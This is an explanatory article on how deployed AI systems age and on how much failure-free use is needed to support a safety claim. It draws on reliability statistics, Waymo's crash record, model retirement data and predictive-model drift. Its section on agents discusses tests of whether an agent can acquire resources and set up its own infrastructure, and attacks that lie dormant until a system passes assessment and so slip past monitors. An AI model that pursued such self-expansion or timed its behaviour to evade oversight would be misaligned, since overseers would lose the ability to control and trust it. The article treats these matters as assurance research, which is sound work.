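# Verifying the Safety of Ageing AI Systems Before They Are Retired

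## What does it mean for an AI system to age?

An AI system ages when its risk changes with time in service, whatever the cause. Companies use AI systems to answer customers, flag fraudulent payments or write software, and keep them running for months or years before switching them off. During that time, somebody has to judge whether a system is still as safe as it was on its first day, and whether to keep it. Pumps and aircraft engines clearly need such checks because bearings wear and metal cracks, but it is less obvious that anything in a trained model could wear.

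A model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A language model uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software that runs it then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anyone who copies the weights to a new machine ten years from now and repeats the calculation on the same input will get the same probabilities, apart from rounding error. The reply may still differ because of the random choice, just as two replies generated a minute apart may differ.

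In *Software Aging* (1994), Parnas imagined a colleague objecting that a program that is correct today will still be correct in a hundred years, and that if it is wrong then, it was wrong when it was written. Parnas accepted this as true but irrelevant. A program he built in 1960 would still do its job perfectly on a working Bendix computer, but nobody would want it. He attributed software ageing to owners who fail to adapt a product as needs change, and to maintainers who change it without understanding its design. He treated separately the slowdown that occurs when a program never releases the memory it has used, because a clean-up cures it. In an AI system that keeps notes on past conversations, however, the build-up of notes counts as ageing, because they shape what the system does next.

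### The version and what surrounds it

An online shop for kitchen appliances might use an AI assistant to answer its customers. The assistant runs on a particular version of an outside developer's language model, meaning one specific set of weights released on a given date under a given name. The harness is everything around the model: the shop's instructions on tone and returns, a memory of earlier conversations, a tool that issues refunds, a filter against abusive messages, and the serving software. The version and the harness together make up the system that customers use. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, describe AI agents in much the same way, though they count the model as part of the harness. They argue that reliability over time is a property of the whole system, because its state keeps changing while the weights stay frozen.

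How a system ages depends on what kind of system it is. A predictive model turns a record into a score, such as the probability that a payment is fraudulent, and it ages mainly through changes in the world that produces those records. A language model usually reaches its users through a company's servers, so the company can change the underlying system while keeping its name. An agent is a language model that uses tools, often over many steps, and may carry memory from one session to the next. The shop's assistant is a simple agent.

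The risk from an AI system, such as a shop's customer service assistant, can change in five ways. First, the world changes. The shop may start to sell gas hobs, so that customers ask about leaks, a subject on which nobody tested the assistant. Second, the way the system is served changes. The shop may rewrite the instructions, or the developer may alter the serving software or even the weights behind the same name, perhaps without telling users. Third, memory accumulates, and the assistant may eventually have so many notes that it applies one customer's refund terms to another. Fourth, outsiders learn new attacks and uses. For example, people may discover and share a wording that gets the assistant to grant refunds it should refuse. Fifth, old faults surface. The assistant may have misread five-year warranties since its first day, but the error shows only when the first of them nears its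 end.

The routes overlap, since a question about a gas leak may be new to the shop and also expose a weakness that was always in the weights. Telling them apart still matters because they need different remedies. A rollback, meaning a return to an earlier version or setting, undoes a bad change in the serving but doesn't help when the world has changed. Small changes can also carry large risks. According to the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), new prompt templates, memory policies or tool lists can reopen privacy leaks that developers had already closed, without any retraining. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) adds that users adapt their behaviour to a system, and that new capabilities can surface when somebody connects a tool or when many people use the system. Both papers base these claims on reasoning about how such systems work, and neither gives a figure for how often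 these problems occur.

### Failure rates and the mix of uses

A failure rate is the probability of a defined failure per use, or per hour of operation. The definition matters because the shop could count wrongful refunds or dangerous advice about gas, and one rate may fall while the other rises.

Reliability engineers also need to know how the rate depends on age, and for that they use the conditional failure rate, the failure rate at a given age among items that have survived to that age. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, gives the standard definition. Let F(t) be the probability that an item has failed by time t, f(t) the corresponding density, and R(t) = 1 − F(t) the probability that it has survived. Then

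λ(t) = lim (Δt → 0) [F(t + Δt) − F(t)] / [Δt · R(t)] = f(t) / R(t).

Suppose 900 of 1,000 pumps are still running after a year and nine of them fail in the following month. The conditional failure rate, λ, is 9/900, or 1 per cent a month. If λ never changes, the probability of surviving to time t is R(t) = e^(−λt). An item is then equally likely to last another month at any age, so it does not age. If λ rises, the item is ageing in the ordinary, harmful sense.

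The definition applies to items that nobody repairs, so it fits an AI system imperfectly. The assistant can fail on one request and answer the next well, and its operators patch it in between. The assistant also has several ages at once: the time since the developer released the version, since the shop last changed the harness, and since anyone last cleared the memory.

The failure rate also depends on the usage profile, the mix of inputs and conditions that a system meets in service. If p_k is the share of uses that are of kind k, and q_k is the probability of failure on each such use, the overall rate is the sum of p_k × q_k. Suppose the assistant fails once in 10,000 ordinary questions and once in 100 questions about gas. If gas makes up 5 per cent of the traffic, the assistant fails in about 6 of every 10,000 conversations. If a product recall raises that share to 30 per cent, it fails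 in about 31, roughly five times as many, even though no q_k has changed.

In *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing* (1995), Wohlin worked through a fuller example with assumed figures. A telephone system has four services and an estimated fifteen faults. Testers following the expected usage find and fix seven of them, and the software meets its requirement of 50 time units between failures. Wohlin then simulated a changed usage profile with the eight remaining faults in place. The first failure came after 10.25 units, although the software had not changed since passing its test. The second came one unit later, and the interval between failures did not exceed 50 units until the seventh. Because the figures were assumed and this was a single random run, the example shows how a change in usage can make software less reliable, but gives little indication of how large the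 effect usually is. Wohlin also gives a more general reason to expect the original reliability estimate to be too optimistic after usage changes. Testers concentrate on the parts they expect to be used most, so a shift in usage tends to move activity towards the parts they examined least. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) makes a measured version of the point for robots, arguing that earlier safety claims do not all lapse on the day of deployment, but none of them stays valid automatically.

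### Less accurate, less safe, less valuable

People who call a system outdated may mean that it has become less accurate, less safe, or less valuable than its rivals, and each of these can happen without the others. If a shop shortens its returns period and its AI assistant keeps quoting the old one, the assistant has become less accurate, and some customers will be annoyed. If somebody finds a way to make it reveal other people's addresses, it has become less safe, even though it answers ordinary questions as well as before. If a competitor releases a better model at the same price, the assistant has become less valuable although its behaviour hasn't changed. Parnas's program of 1960 had aged only in this last way.

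Accuracy and safety also differ because safety depends on where and how a system is used. A column on software safety in Communications of the ACM gives the example of a gun that is equally reliable wherever it is fired, but safe in an empty desert and very dangerous in a crowded shopping mall. Its main example is the guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket, which worked safely there but led to the loss of an Ariane 5 when engineers reused it. The column concludes that safety belongs to a whole system in its surroundings and never to the software alone, partly because, it argues, only physical energy does harm. That premise is too narrow for a chat assistant, whose bad advice does harm through the person who follows it. The conclusion still holds, since the harm depends on who is asking and what they do next.

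Claims that a system is safe also differ in strength. A proof would show that a defined failure cannot occur. The column is sceptical that software for real machinery can be proved safe in this way, because engineers estimate that one aircraft collision-avoidance system has about 10^40 possible states, far too many to test, and formal verification shows only that two formal models agree. In the accidents its author studied, the fault nearly always lay in the requirements, which formal verification takes as given. For a language model, there is seldom even a formal definition of "harmless reply" to check against.

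A bound is a weaker claim, such as that wrongful refunds occur in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations, at 95 per cent confidence, under last quarter's usage profile. A tighter bound takes more failure-free uses to establish, and any such bound holds only while the usage profile stays the same. A report that testers found no problem is weaker still. No bound follows from it unless the testers also state how many trials they ran, of what kinds, and how likely they were to notice a failure.

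### How long versions live

How much evidence anyone can gather depends on how long a version stays in service. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2 December 2026) provides the best measurements so far. Zhang, Zhang and Xu used 437 archived copies of OpenRouter's rankings page and OpenRouter's own data to reconstruct weekly sales on the marketplace, which resells access to models from nearly every major developer. The data cover 358 versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. They class a version as "frontier" if its capability at launch put it in the top tenth of the versions then available, and they begin measuring four weeks after launch to exclude the period when buyers are still taking it up.

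The median frontier version lost half of its share of the marketplace's revenue in twelve weeks and three quarters in twenty weeks. After a year it kept about 4 per cent of its original share. But the market grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year, so a version can lose most of its share and still handle plenty of work. Among frontier versions still on sale at the end of that year, the median one earned only 8 per cent less than at the start.

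Newer versions from rival developers took about four fifths of the lost share, and the developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how closely buyers treat them as substitutes. The version's own loss of appeal accounted for about 1 per cent of the decline, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Buyers' preferences are a poor guide to safety, and the result is also weak evidence that versions do not deteriorate in service. The calculation uses versions at least 26 weeks old with unchanged prices as a fixed benchmark, so a decline common to all old versions would show up as a gain for their rivals. When Zhang and colleagues excluded from the benchmark old versions that had slowed down, lost hosting companies or received a retirement notice, the part due to the version's own loss of appeal rose to 16 per cent.

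Retirement here means the end of service for any reason. Zhang and colleagues collected the published retirement schedules of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. Across 141 dated releases, the median service life was 16 months, with medians by developer ranging from 10 months at Google to 18 at OpenAI. Deprecation, the announcement that a version will be retired, came a median of 11 months after release. By then the version held 2.5 per cent of its peak share and had earned 88 per cent of its lifetime revenue on the marketplace. The schedules list only dates and a recommended replacement, so the motive must be inferred, but the timing suggests that developers usually retire versions because they are obsolete. In a withdrawal, a developer takes a system out of service because of a fault or a risk, and would have no reason to wait until the buyers had left.

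OpenRouter's customers switch models unusually quickly. They can do so by changing one line of text, and the data don't include large companies with negotiated contracts or the developers' own consumer products. Even among these customers, the pace varies by type of work. A frontier version's share halves in 9 weeks in programming and 38 weeks in health, and shows no measurable decline in translation.

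*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) found that public software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub were much slower to move. An estimated 82 per cent of the code changes that moved a project off a retired model came after the shutdown date. Kim left out projects that moved more than 30 days before the announcement, so the figure covers only those that stayed longer and does not show how many there were. The two studies are broadly consistent. Attentive buyers leave within months, and the users who remain at the end include many who have not looked at the model for some time, which is a concern when the system is ageing.

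A short service life leaves little time to gather evidence about a model. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, matched 8,931 mentions of models in the abstracts of biomedical papers to the models' retirement dates. In 42 per cent of cases, the model had already been retired when the paper appeared or was due to be retired within two years. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 was in service from June 2024 to October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that used it came out after its retirement. A popular version can be used millions of times in a few weeks, so the difficulty is often too little calendar time rather than too little use. No amount of traffic in one spring can show how a version will cope with next year's products or attacks.

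Models with openly published weights have no retirement date, and anyone may run them for as long as they like. With other models, a system stays in service after the version it runs on is retired. Versions last a median of 16 months, so an assistant that stays in service for four years will run on about three of them in turn. The safety record of one version does not automatically apply to the next. The checklist for providers in *Silent Updates* (2026) therefore includes whether an outsider can trace the model now in service to a published safety evaluation, and whether the provider repeats that evaluation when the model changes.

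## How much trouble-free use would show that a system is safe?

If a system has been in service for some time without a failure, how strongly that record supports a claim of safety depends mostly on how many uses it covers. The number needed is larger than most people expect.

Let p be the probability of failure on each use, and assume that p never changes and that one use does not affect the next. The probability of n clean uses in a row is then (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce so clean a run less than 5 per cent of the time. The borderline value satisfies

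(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Read the other way, n clean uses rule out failure rates above 3/n at 95 per cent confidence.

A shop owner needs 30 million conversations without a failure to show that the shop's assistant gives dangerous advice in fewer than one in ten million. At 10,000 conversations a day, that takes just over eight years, but the median version stays in service for only 16 months. The 30 million figure is also enough only if someone notices every failure. If the shop's detector catches only half of them, the owner needs 60 million conversations without a recorded failure, because the recorded rate is half the true rate. With perfect detection, a single failure raises the requirement from 30 million conversations to about 47 million, and two failures raise it to about 63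 million.

For equipment that runs continuously, engineers measure trouble-free use in hours. A common target for catastrophic failures in aircraft systems is fewer than one per billion hours, which takes three billion failure-free hours to demonstrate. One copy would need about 342,000 years, and 1,000 copies would need 342 years. A million copies of an AI model would need about four months, so the demonstration might seem practical for widely used AI systems.

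Running many copies of a system at once gathers evidence faster for only some kinds of fault. If a fault depends on what an individual user types, a thousand copies get a thousand times as many chances to trigger it, so their hours can be added together. But if the serving software mishandles 29 February, a thousand copies could run cleanly from March to the following January, collect more than 900 years of service between them, and then all fail on the same day. For a trigger that reaches every copy at once, a thousand copies running for a year provide one year of evidence. Pumps of the same design also share design faults, but each pump wears in its own way. Copies of a model have much more in common, because their weights are identical and their serving software often is too.

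### Even odds

The classic treatment of these limits is Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). They defended the billion-hour target as reasonable, since even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, but they were concerned that nobody could show that complex software met it. They found that, for an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours, so it has only even odds of running for as long again without failure.

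The same result appears if one counts uses. Suppose that before the system goes into service every value of p between 0 and 1 seems equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After n clean uses, the plausibility of each value is proportional to (1 − p)^n. Averaging the chance of m further clean uses over all values of p gives

∫(1 − p)^(n+m) dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

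When m equals n, this probability is just over one half. For a 95 per cent chance of no failures, the past record has to be about 19 times as long as the period being predicted. By this estimate, a version with 16 clean months and steady traffic has a 95 per cent chance of staying clean for slightly less than four more weeks. The result fits the earlier bound, since n clean uses cannot rule out failure rates of up to 3/n, and at 3/n the next n uses would produce three failures on average.

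One objection is that nobody is as ignorant as a uniform prior assumes. It implies a 50 per cent chance of failure on the first use, and no company would release such a product. Littlewood and Strigini conceded that their version of total ignorance was unrealistic, and worked a second example with genuine prior beliefs. In that example, the system must have an even chance of surviving a million hours, and it is tested for 1,000 hours without failing. In one typical case, an observer who accepts the system after the test must have believed beforehand that it had a 45.8 per cent chance of surviving a million hours. The test raised that figure only to 50 per cent.

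Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as it goes on. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from the testing of a command and control system, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that often cause failures are found and removed early, and the ones that rarely do remain. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

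Littlewood and Strigini considered other kinds of evidence that might fill the gap and found each useful but weak. If a developer's methods have produced n products and all were good, a uniform prior gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next will be good, or six in seven after five successes. This assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody had a convincing way to measure that for software. Back-up versions written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for everyone. A proof covers a formal description of the product, which may not match the real one. Combining all this evidence raises confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. Littlewood and Strigini therefore favoured designing the surroundings so that less depends on the software, and cited British nuclear guidelines that did not allow anyone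 to assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the argument in a 2011 newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, and thought the basic message still held. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but this shifted the doubt to the test equipment and the program that judges the answers. They also complained that other authors attributed fixed numerical limits to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had proposed none, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. If they were writing the original paper again, they would put more weight on how confident anyone can be in a claimed failure rate, as distinct from how low the rate is.

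A developer can generate millions of test conversations before releasing a language model, so the number of tests is seldom the obstacle. It is harder to tell whether the tests resemble what users will ask, and whether the grader, often another language model, detects harmful replies.

### What prior evidence can add

Most assessors know something before testing starts, but rarely enough to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that a complete prior usually contains hidden assumptions that nobody has justified. These would have little effect if the data included many failures, but with few or no failures they can determine the conclusion. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. Many complete priors are consistent with those beliefs,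 and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

For a clean record the calculation is short. Suppose the assessor believes with probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than ε, and wants to claim that it is no higher than some larger value p. The least favourable prior places all of θ exactly at ε and everything else just above p, where a dangerous system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n clean uses, the guaranteed confidence in the claim is

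θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

With the shop's target of one in ten million and ε set at one in a hundred million, an assessor who starts 90 per cent sure of the stricter figure reaches 95 per cent confidence in the target after 8.3 million clean conversations, compared with 30 million under the zero-failure bound. An assessor who starts 50 per cent sure needs 33 million, and one who starts 10 per cent sure needs 57 million. Prior evidence therefore saves a great deal of testing only if it is already strong, and an assessor with weak evidence needs more testing than one who ignores the prior altogether. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly suggests that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the test mileage required for self-driving vehicles to a feasible level.

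Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, mention successful operation elsewhere, detailed analysis of parts of the code and the quality of the development process as possible sources of such confidence. They also give a general solution for the worst-case probability that the next m uses will be free of failures, given any number of past successes and failures. They caution that a prior that is conservative for one claim may be too optimistic for another, and cite earlier work in which small departures from independence between uses changed the results considerably.

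For a new version of a language model, the natural source of evidence for θ is its predecessor's record. Other researchers have adapted the method to vehicles whose software changes, but they have to assume that the change was an improvement. That assumption is hard to support for language models, because retraining can alter behaviour anywhere and there is still no accepted way to measure how similar two versions are in the respects that matter for safety. Setting θ at 90 per cent would be a judgement about the developer's process, and 22 million conversations' worth of testing would depend on that judgement.

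### Waymo's 271 million miles

Robotaxis provide the best public test of the arithmetic. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares how many crashes its cars have had with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

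The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo's cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 per cent, or 841 crashes. With about 180 such crashes on record, chance can shift the estimate by only about 15 per cent either way. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study by a research institute that American insurers fund, also found a reduction, of 68 per cent, in crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police.

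Crashes with serious or fatal injuries are rarer, but Waymo also reports 95 per cent fewer of these. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about three where human drivers would have had 58. Three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of up to about nine, which would still be less than a sixth of the human figure.

For deaths alone, at 1.25 per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate in 2023, the zero-failure bound requires 240 million miles without a death. Waymo has passed that distance, but human driving has become safer. NHTSA (2026), the federal road-safety regulator, estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024, which raises the requirement to about 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise it to 303 million. The National Safety Council's *Traffic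 Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives a separate estimate of 1.12 for the first half of the year. Waymo's mileage is therefore close to the minimum distance at which a record without deaths would show that its cars are no deadlier than average.

Its record does include deaths, however. In January 2025, a speeding Tesla hit an empty, stationary Waymo in San Francisco, and the crash killed someone. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, and another car then struck the rider and drove off. The company said the Waymo was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian (Boing Boing, 2025). A third death came after the June cut-off. *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (CBS News, 2026) reports that a car in Dallas threw the victim against a Waymo in the opposite lane.

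Two deaths in 271 million miles rule out only rates above about 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, twice the human average. A fleet with the same death rate as the average American vehicle would have two or fewer deaths over that distance about 43 per cent of the time. To show a rate below 1.10 per 100 million miles, the fleet would have to drive about 570 million miles in total with no more than those two deaths.

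Others seem to have caused both crashes, but if they are left out for that reason, the human benchmark must leave out such crashes too. The national rate is also only a rough benchmark. It covers rural roads and freeways, whereas Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that Waymo's cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance. It also counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, while Waymo's tally includes every crash in which one of its moving or waiting cars was hit, which biases the comparison against Waymo. One could infer the death rate from the steep fall in serious injuries only if deaths made up the same share of serious crashes as they do for human drivers. Waymo has too few serious crashes on record to check this: about three, two of them presumably the fatal ones. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, 2026) gave the answer "We Don't Know" in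 its headline, and that is still a fair answer for deaths.

The software also changed over those miles. Waymo approves each software release separately, but the mileage pools all of them. Waymo (2026) had counted just over 220 million miles by the end of March, so nearly a fifth of the total came in the following three months. If a single release had driven all of those 50 million miles without a death, its own record would have ruled out only death rates above six per 100 million miles, more than five times the human average. The pooled figure describes a series of releases and the process that approved them, which is useful evidence about the next release, but Littlewood and Strigini judged this kind of evidence from past products to be modest. Waymo says that it decides beforehand whether a release is safe enough, using a structured argument known as a safety case, and that the mileage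 serves as a check afterwards.

Few other operators publish the mileage, n, needed to calculate even this bound. The IIHS researchers note that other companies publish theirs sparingly or not at all, and that no national rule requires them to.

### When the assumptions fail

The bound assumes that the system, and therefore p, does not change. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that running the program for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the repair. Strictly, the count of trouble-free uses should restart after every change that could affect the failure in question. If an assistant's owner rewrites its instructions every month, there is never more than a month of evidence about the current version, unless someone can argue that the changes were harmless.

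Because p also depends on the usage profile, a test with the wrong mix of inputs gives the wrong figure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes an image classifier that scores 94 per cent on a test with nine cats for every dog, 86 per cent with nine dogs for every cat, and 90.7 per cent with cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany.

A clean record supports weaker claims about rare kinds of use. If one in a hundred of the shop's customers asks about gas, 30 million clean conversations include 300,000 about gas, enough to rule out failure rates above one in 100,000 for that subject. The limit for all conversations together, one in ten million, is a hundred times lower, but it is a poor guide to how the system would do if a recall led many more customers to ask about gas. Waymo's record has a similar gap, since the cities where it operates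 have no appreciable snowfall.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, argue that a single failure probability is rarely adequate for components built on machine learning. They divide the operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, tally successes and failures separately for each, and weight the results by how often each situation occurs. When they applied this method to a detector that finds people in road scenes, it exposed local weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single pooled figure had hidden. However, each situation needs its own evidence, so twenty equally common situations, each held to the original standard, need twenty times as much use in total.

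A clean record may also mean that nobody saw the failures. If a detector catches a share d of them, the requirement becomes 3/(pd), so a detector that catches one in a hundred raises it from 30 million conversations to three billion. This correction works only if d is known and every failure is equally likely to be caught. Some kinds of failure may never be caught. For example, a customer who follows bad advice and falls ill a month later may never connect the two, and that case will stay out of the record however much more traffic there is. Crashes are hard to miss, which is one reason to trust Waymo's figures more than a chat service's complaint log. The human crash figures used for comparison need more correction, because about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

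Logs can also record too little detail about failures. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether to overrule a car's planned move. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, and the two have very different consequences. The paper shows that a log which records only that a failure occurred can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to interpret it cautiously. Classifying the failures is also difficult, because if the car brakes and no accident follows, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends on the model they use.

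### Agents that try again, and adversaries that wait

With an agent, the failure that the owner fears may be the agent's success at a long task over many attempts, such as acquiring resources and setting up its own infrastructure. To test whether an agent can do this, a developer usually splits the task into milestones and runs the agent several times from a prepared state before each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 30 October 2026) calls the result a clean sheet if every run fails, and examines what a clean sheet implies about a campaign of many attempts.

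The amount of trouble-free use needed to show that a system is safe depends heavily on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails. Suppose the agent must pass k milestones, has a small probability p of passing each one on a given try, and makes B tries in total. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs k successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is roughly B × p^k. If it keeps its progress, the chance is roughly (Bp)^k/k!, which grows far faster with the number of tries.

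Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to a published evaluation from 2024, in which two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. They used these failures to calculate how many attempts the agent could make with 97.5 per cent confidence that its chance of finishing was at most 1 per cent. If each failure wipes out all progress, the answer is 169 attempts, or 185 with a more exact computer-assisted calculation. If progress survives, it is ten. To show that the chance is at most one in 10,000 over a million attempts, the evaluator would need about 1,200 failed test runs if progress is lost and 16 million if it survives.

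These guarantees are mathematically sound under their assumptions, but one is hard to meet. At every point in the campaign, whatever has happened before, the agent must be no more likely to pass a milestone than it was from the prepared state in the test. An agent that learns from its failed attempts breaks this condition, and so does one that finds a route around a milestone. The test runs cannot show whether the condition holds. An agent that keeps notes between sessions may both retain its progress and improve, so the less favourable figures look safer to use, though even they could be too optimistic.

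The argument so far also assumes that nobody chooses the inputs to cause a failure. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) drops this assumption. It considers an adversary who has continuing access to the system's inputs, does nothing during the assessment, and acts once the system has passed. Until then, the evaluator sees exactly what an unattacked system would produce, so no test, however long or clever, can tell the attacked system from an unattacked one.

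Singh calculates how much damage an attack can do after a system passes its assessment. Suppose the system then runs for H uninspected uses, the attack raises the failure probability per use from p to v, and the assessment passes unattacked systems with probability at least 1 − γ. The adversary can cause at least H(v − p)(1 − γ) extra failures on average. For example, if the attack raises the failure rate from 1 to 20 per cent and the assessment passes 95 per cent of unattacked systems, the adversary can cause an average of about 180 extra failures over a thousand uninspected uses. The length of the test does not appear in the formula, so a more demanding test protects better against systems that are bad from the start but not against later attacks.

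Small-scale experiments support this. In a simulation of robots working together, an attack that waited for approval led to commands that put the robots too close to each other in 34 of 36 episodes after the system had passed. The simulation measured commanded distances, not collisions. Without an attack, such commands occurred in 9 of 40 calibration episodes in one setting and 18 of 40 in the other. In a randomised trial with agents doing simulated banking tasks, the attack added an average of 1.98 security violations per series of four tasks (95 per cent interval 1.67 to 2.29).

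The same argument applies to attacks that nobody has invented yet, which are a more ordinary problem than the extreme case of an adversary this patient and well placed. Until such an attack is discovered, the system's record stays as clean as it would if an adversary were waiting, so that record is no evidence about safety afterwards. Singh's limit applies when approval is permanent and nobody inspects the system afterwards, and an owner can change both conditions. When Singh kept a monitor running that could permanently withdraw approval, violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 task opportunities, even though the adversary knew the monitor's rule and could see its running score. The agents also carried out fewer tasks, because a system stops working once it loses approval.

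## Why do predictive models lose accuracy after training?

A predictive model learns a pattern from past records and applies it to new ones. A hospital might use one to estimate how likely a patient is to return as an emergency within a month, based on their age and blood tests. The model's weights stay the same while it is in use, so if it becomes less accurate, either the records have changed or there has been a change in how they relate to what happens to patients.

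Write x for a record and y for the right answer. The probability of meeting a particular pair is

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x),

where P(x) is how common each kind of record is and P(y|x) is how often each answer turns out to be right for that kind. If P(x) changes, the model meets a different mix of cases. If P(y|x) changes, the same record calls for a different prediction. In the sum of p_k × q_k used earlier for the overall failure rate, a change in P(x) alters the shares p_k, and a change in P(y|x) alters the failure probabilities q_k.

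*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives medical examples of changes in a model's inputs and changes in the right answers. A model trained on elderly patients may later be used on younger ones, which changes the inputs. New clinical guidelines may assign a different diagnosis to the same findings, which changes the right answers. An outbreak changes both at once, because more people have symptoms and each person with those symptoms is more likely to have the disease. A change in inputs alone can raise or lower accuracy, depending on which cases become more common.

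### A change that no input monitor can detect

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients each month, and the model flags the 200 who have an abnormal blood test. At first, 100 of the flagged patients and 40 of the other 800 come back as emergencies. The hospital then adopts a drug that protects patients with the abnormal result, and starts sending everyone else home sooner. Now 40 of the flagged patients and 100 of the others come back as emergencies.

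The model's precision, the share of flagged patients who come back, has dropped from 50 to 20 per cent. It used to catch 71 per cent of the returning patients and now catches 29 per cent. But the hospital still sees 200 abnormal results and 800 normal ones, the model still gives them the same scores, and the monthly total of emergency returns is still 140. A monitor that receives only the inputs, or scores calculated from them, gets data from the same distribution as before, so whatever rule it applies, it is no more likely to raise an alarm than before the change. To find the problem, somebody has to match outcomes to individual patients.

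Input monitors can also raise an alarm when little is wrong. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model with 48 inputs that Clalit Health Services uses to predict which chronic patients will need to be hospitalized. In mid-2023, Clalit's monitor detected a shift in the values of lactate dehydrogenase, a blood enzyme, caused by a new testing kit that laboratories had adopted in March. The model gave that enzyme little weight, so the shift apparently had little effect on its predictions, but the same change in a more important input could have had a larger effect.

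### "AI aging" in 32 datasets

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "AI aging" and defined a model's age as the time since its last training on then-current data. The researchers used 32 datasets: delays to flights from 15 American airports, the next day's closing price of 11 shares, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and the next day's temperature and humidity in Basel. They tested a penalised linear regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), gradient boosting (which adds trees one after another, each correcting the last) and a neural network on each dataset.

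They ran 20,000 simulated deployments. In each, they picked a random date t₀, trained a model on the year of data before it, and tested the model on data from dT days later. They measured ageing by the relative error

E(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀),

where MSE is the mean squared error of the predictions. A value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled since training. Choosing t₀ at random separates the age of the model from the calendar date, so one bad year in the data cannot pass for ageing. Vela and colleagues also left out any combination of model and dataset that predicted poorly to begin with, and any dataset with abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted.

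Some models barely aged over several years. Others got worse gradually, and a few worked well for a long time and then failed suddenly. In others, the typical error stayed low while the gap between good and bad predictions widened, a change that an average would not reveal. Errors in the airport and clinic predictions also rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, although the original data had no obvious seasonal pattern. A weather model trained on three months of data had a stronger cycle and higher peaks of error than one trained on a full year.

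People often quote the finding by Vela and colleagues that 91 per cent of models degrade. The figure is a share of 128 combinations of model type and dataset, and 26 of the 32 datasets concern flight delays or share prices. Vela and colleagues do not say how much worse a model had to get to count as degraded. Elsewhere in the paper they call a model accurate as long as its squared error is less than double the initial value, but nothing indicates that they used that threshold for the 91 per cent figure. The figure therefore does not measure how fast or how badly models age, and none of the 128 combinations was a system in service. A 2026 review, *High Time for Pathology AI*, warns against treating the figure as the share of pathology tools that will degrade.

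The evidence from Vela and colleagues supports the claim that the amount of drift in the data is a poor guide to how much accuracy a particular model will lose from it. They also concluded that ageing is separate from drift and has its true causes in the models, which goes too far, because a fixed model's expected error would stay the same if P(x, y) did. Their datasets had no abrupt changes, but they did have slow trends and seasons, and the relationships between inputs and outcomes could change without showing in a plot of the outcomes.

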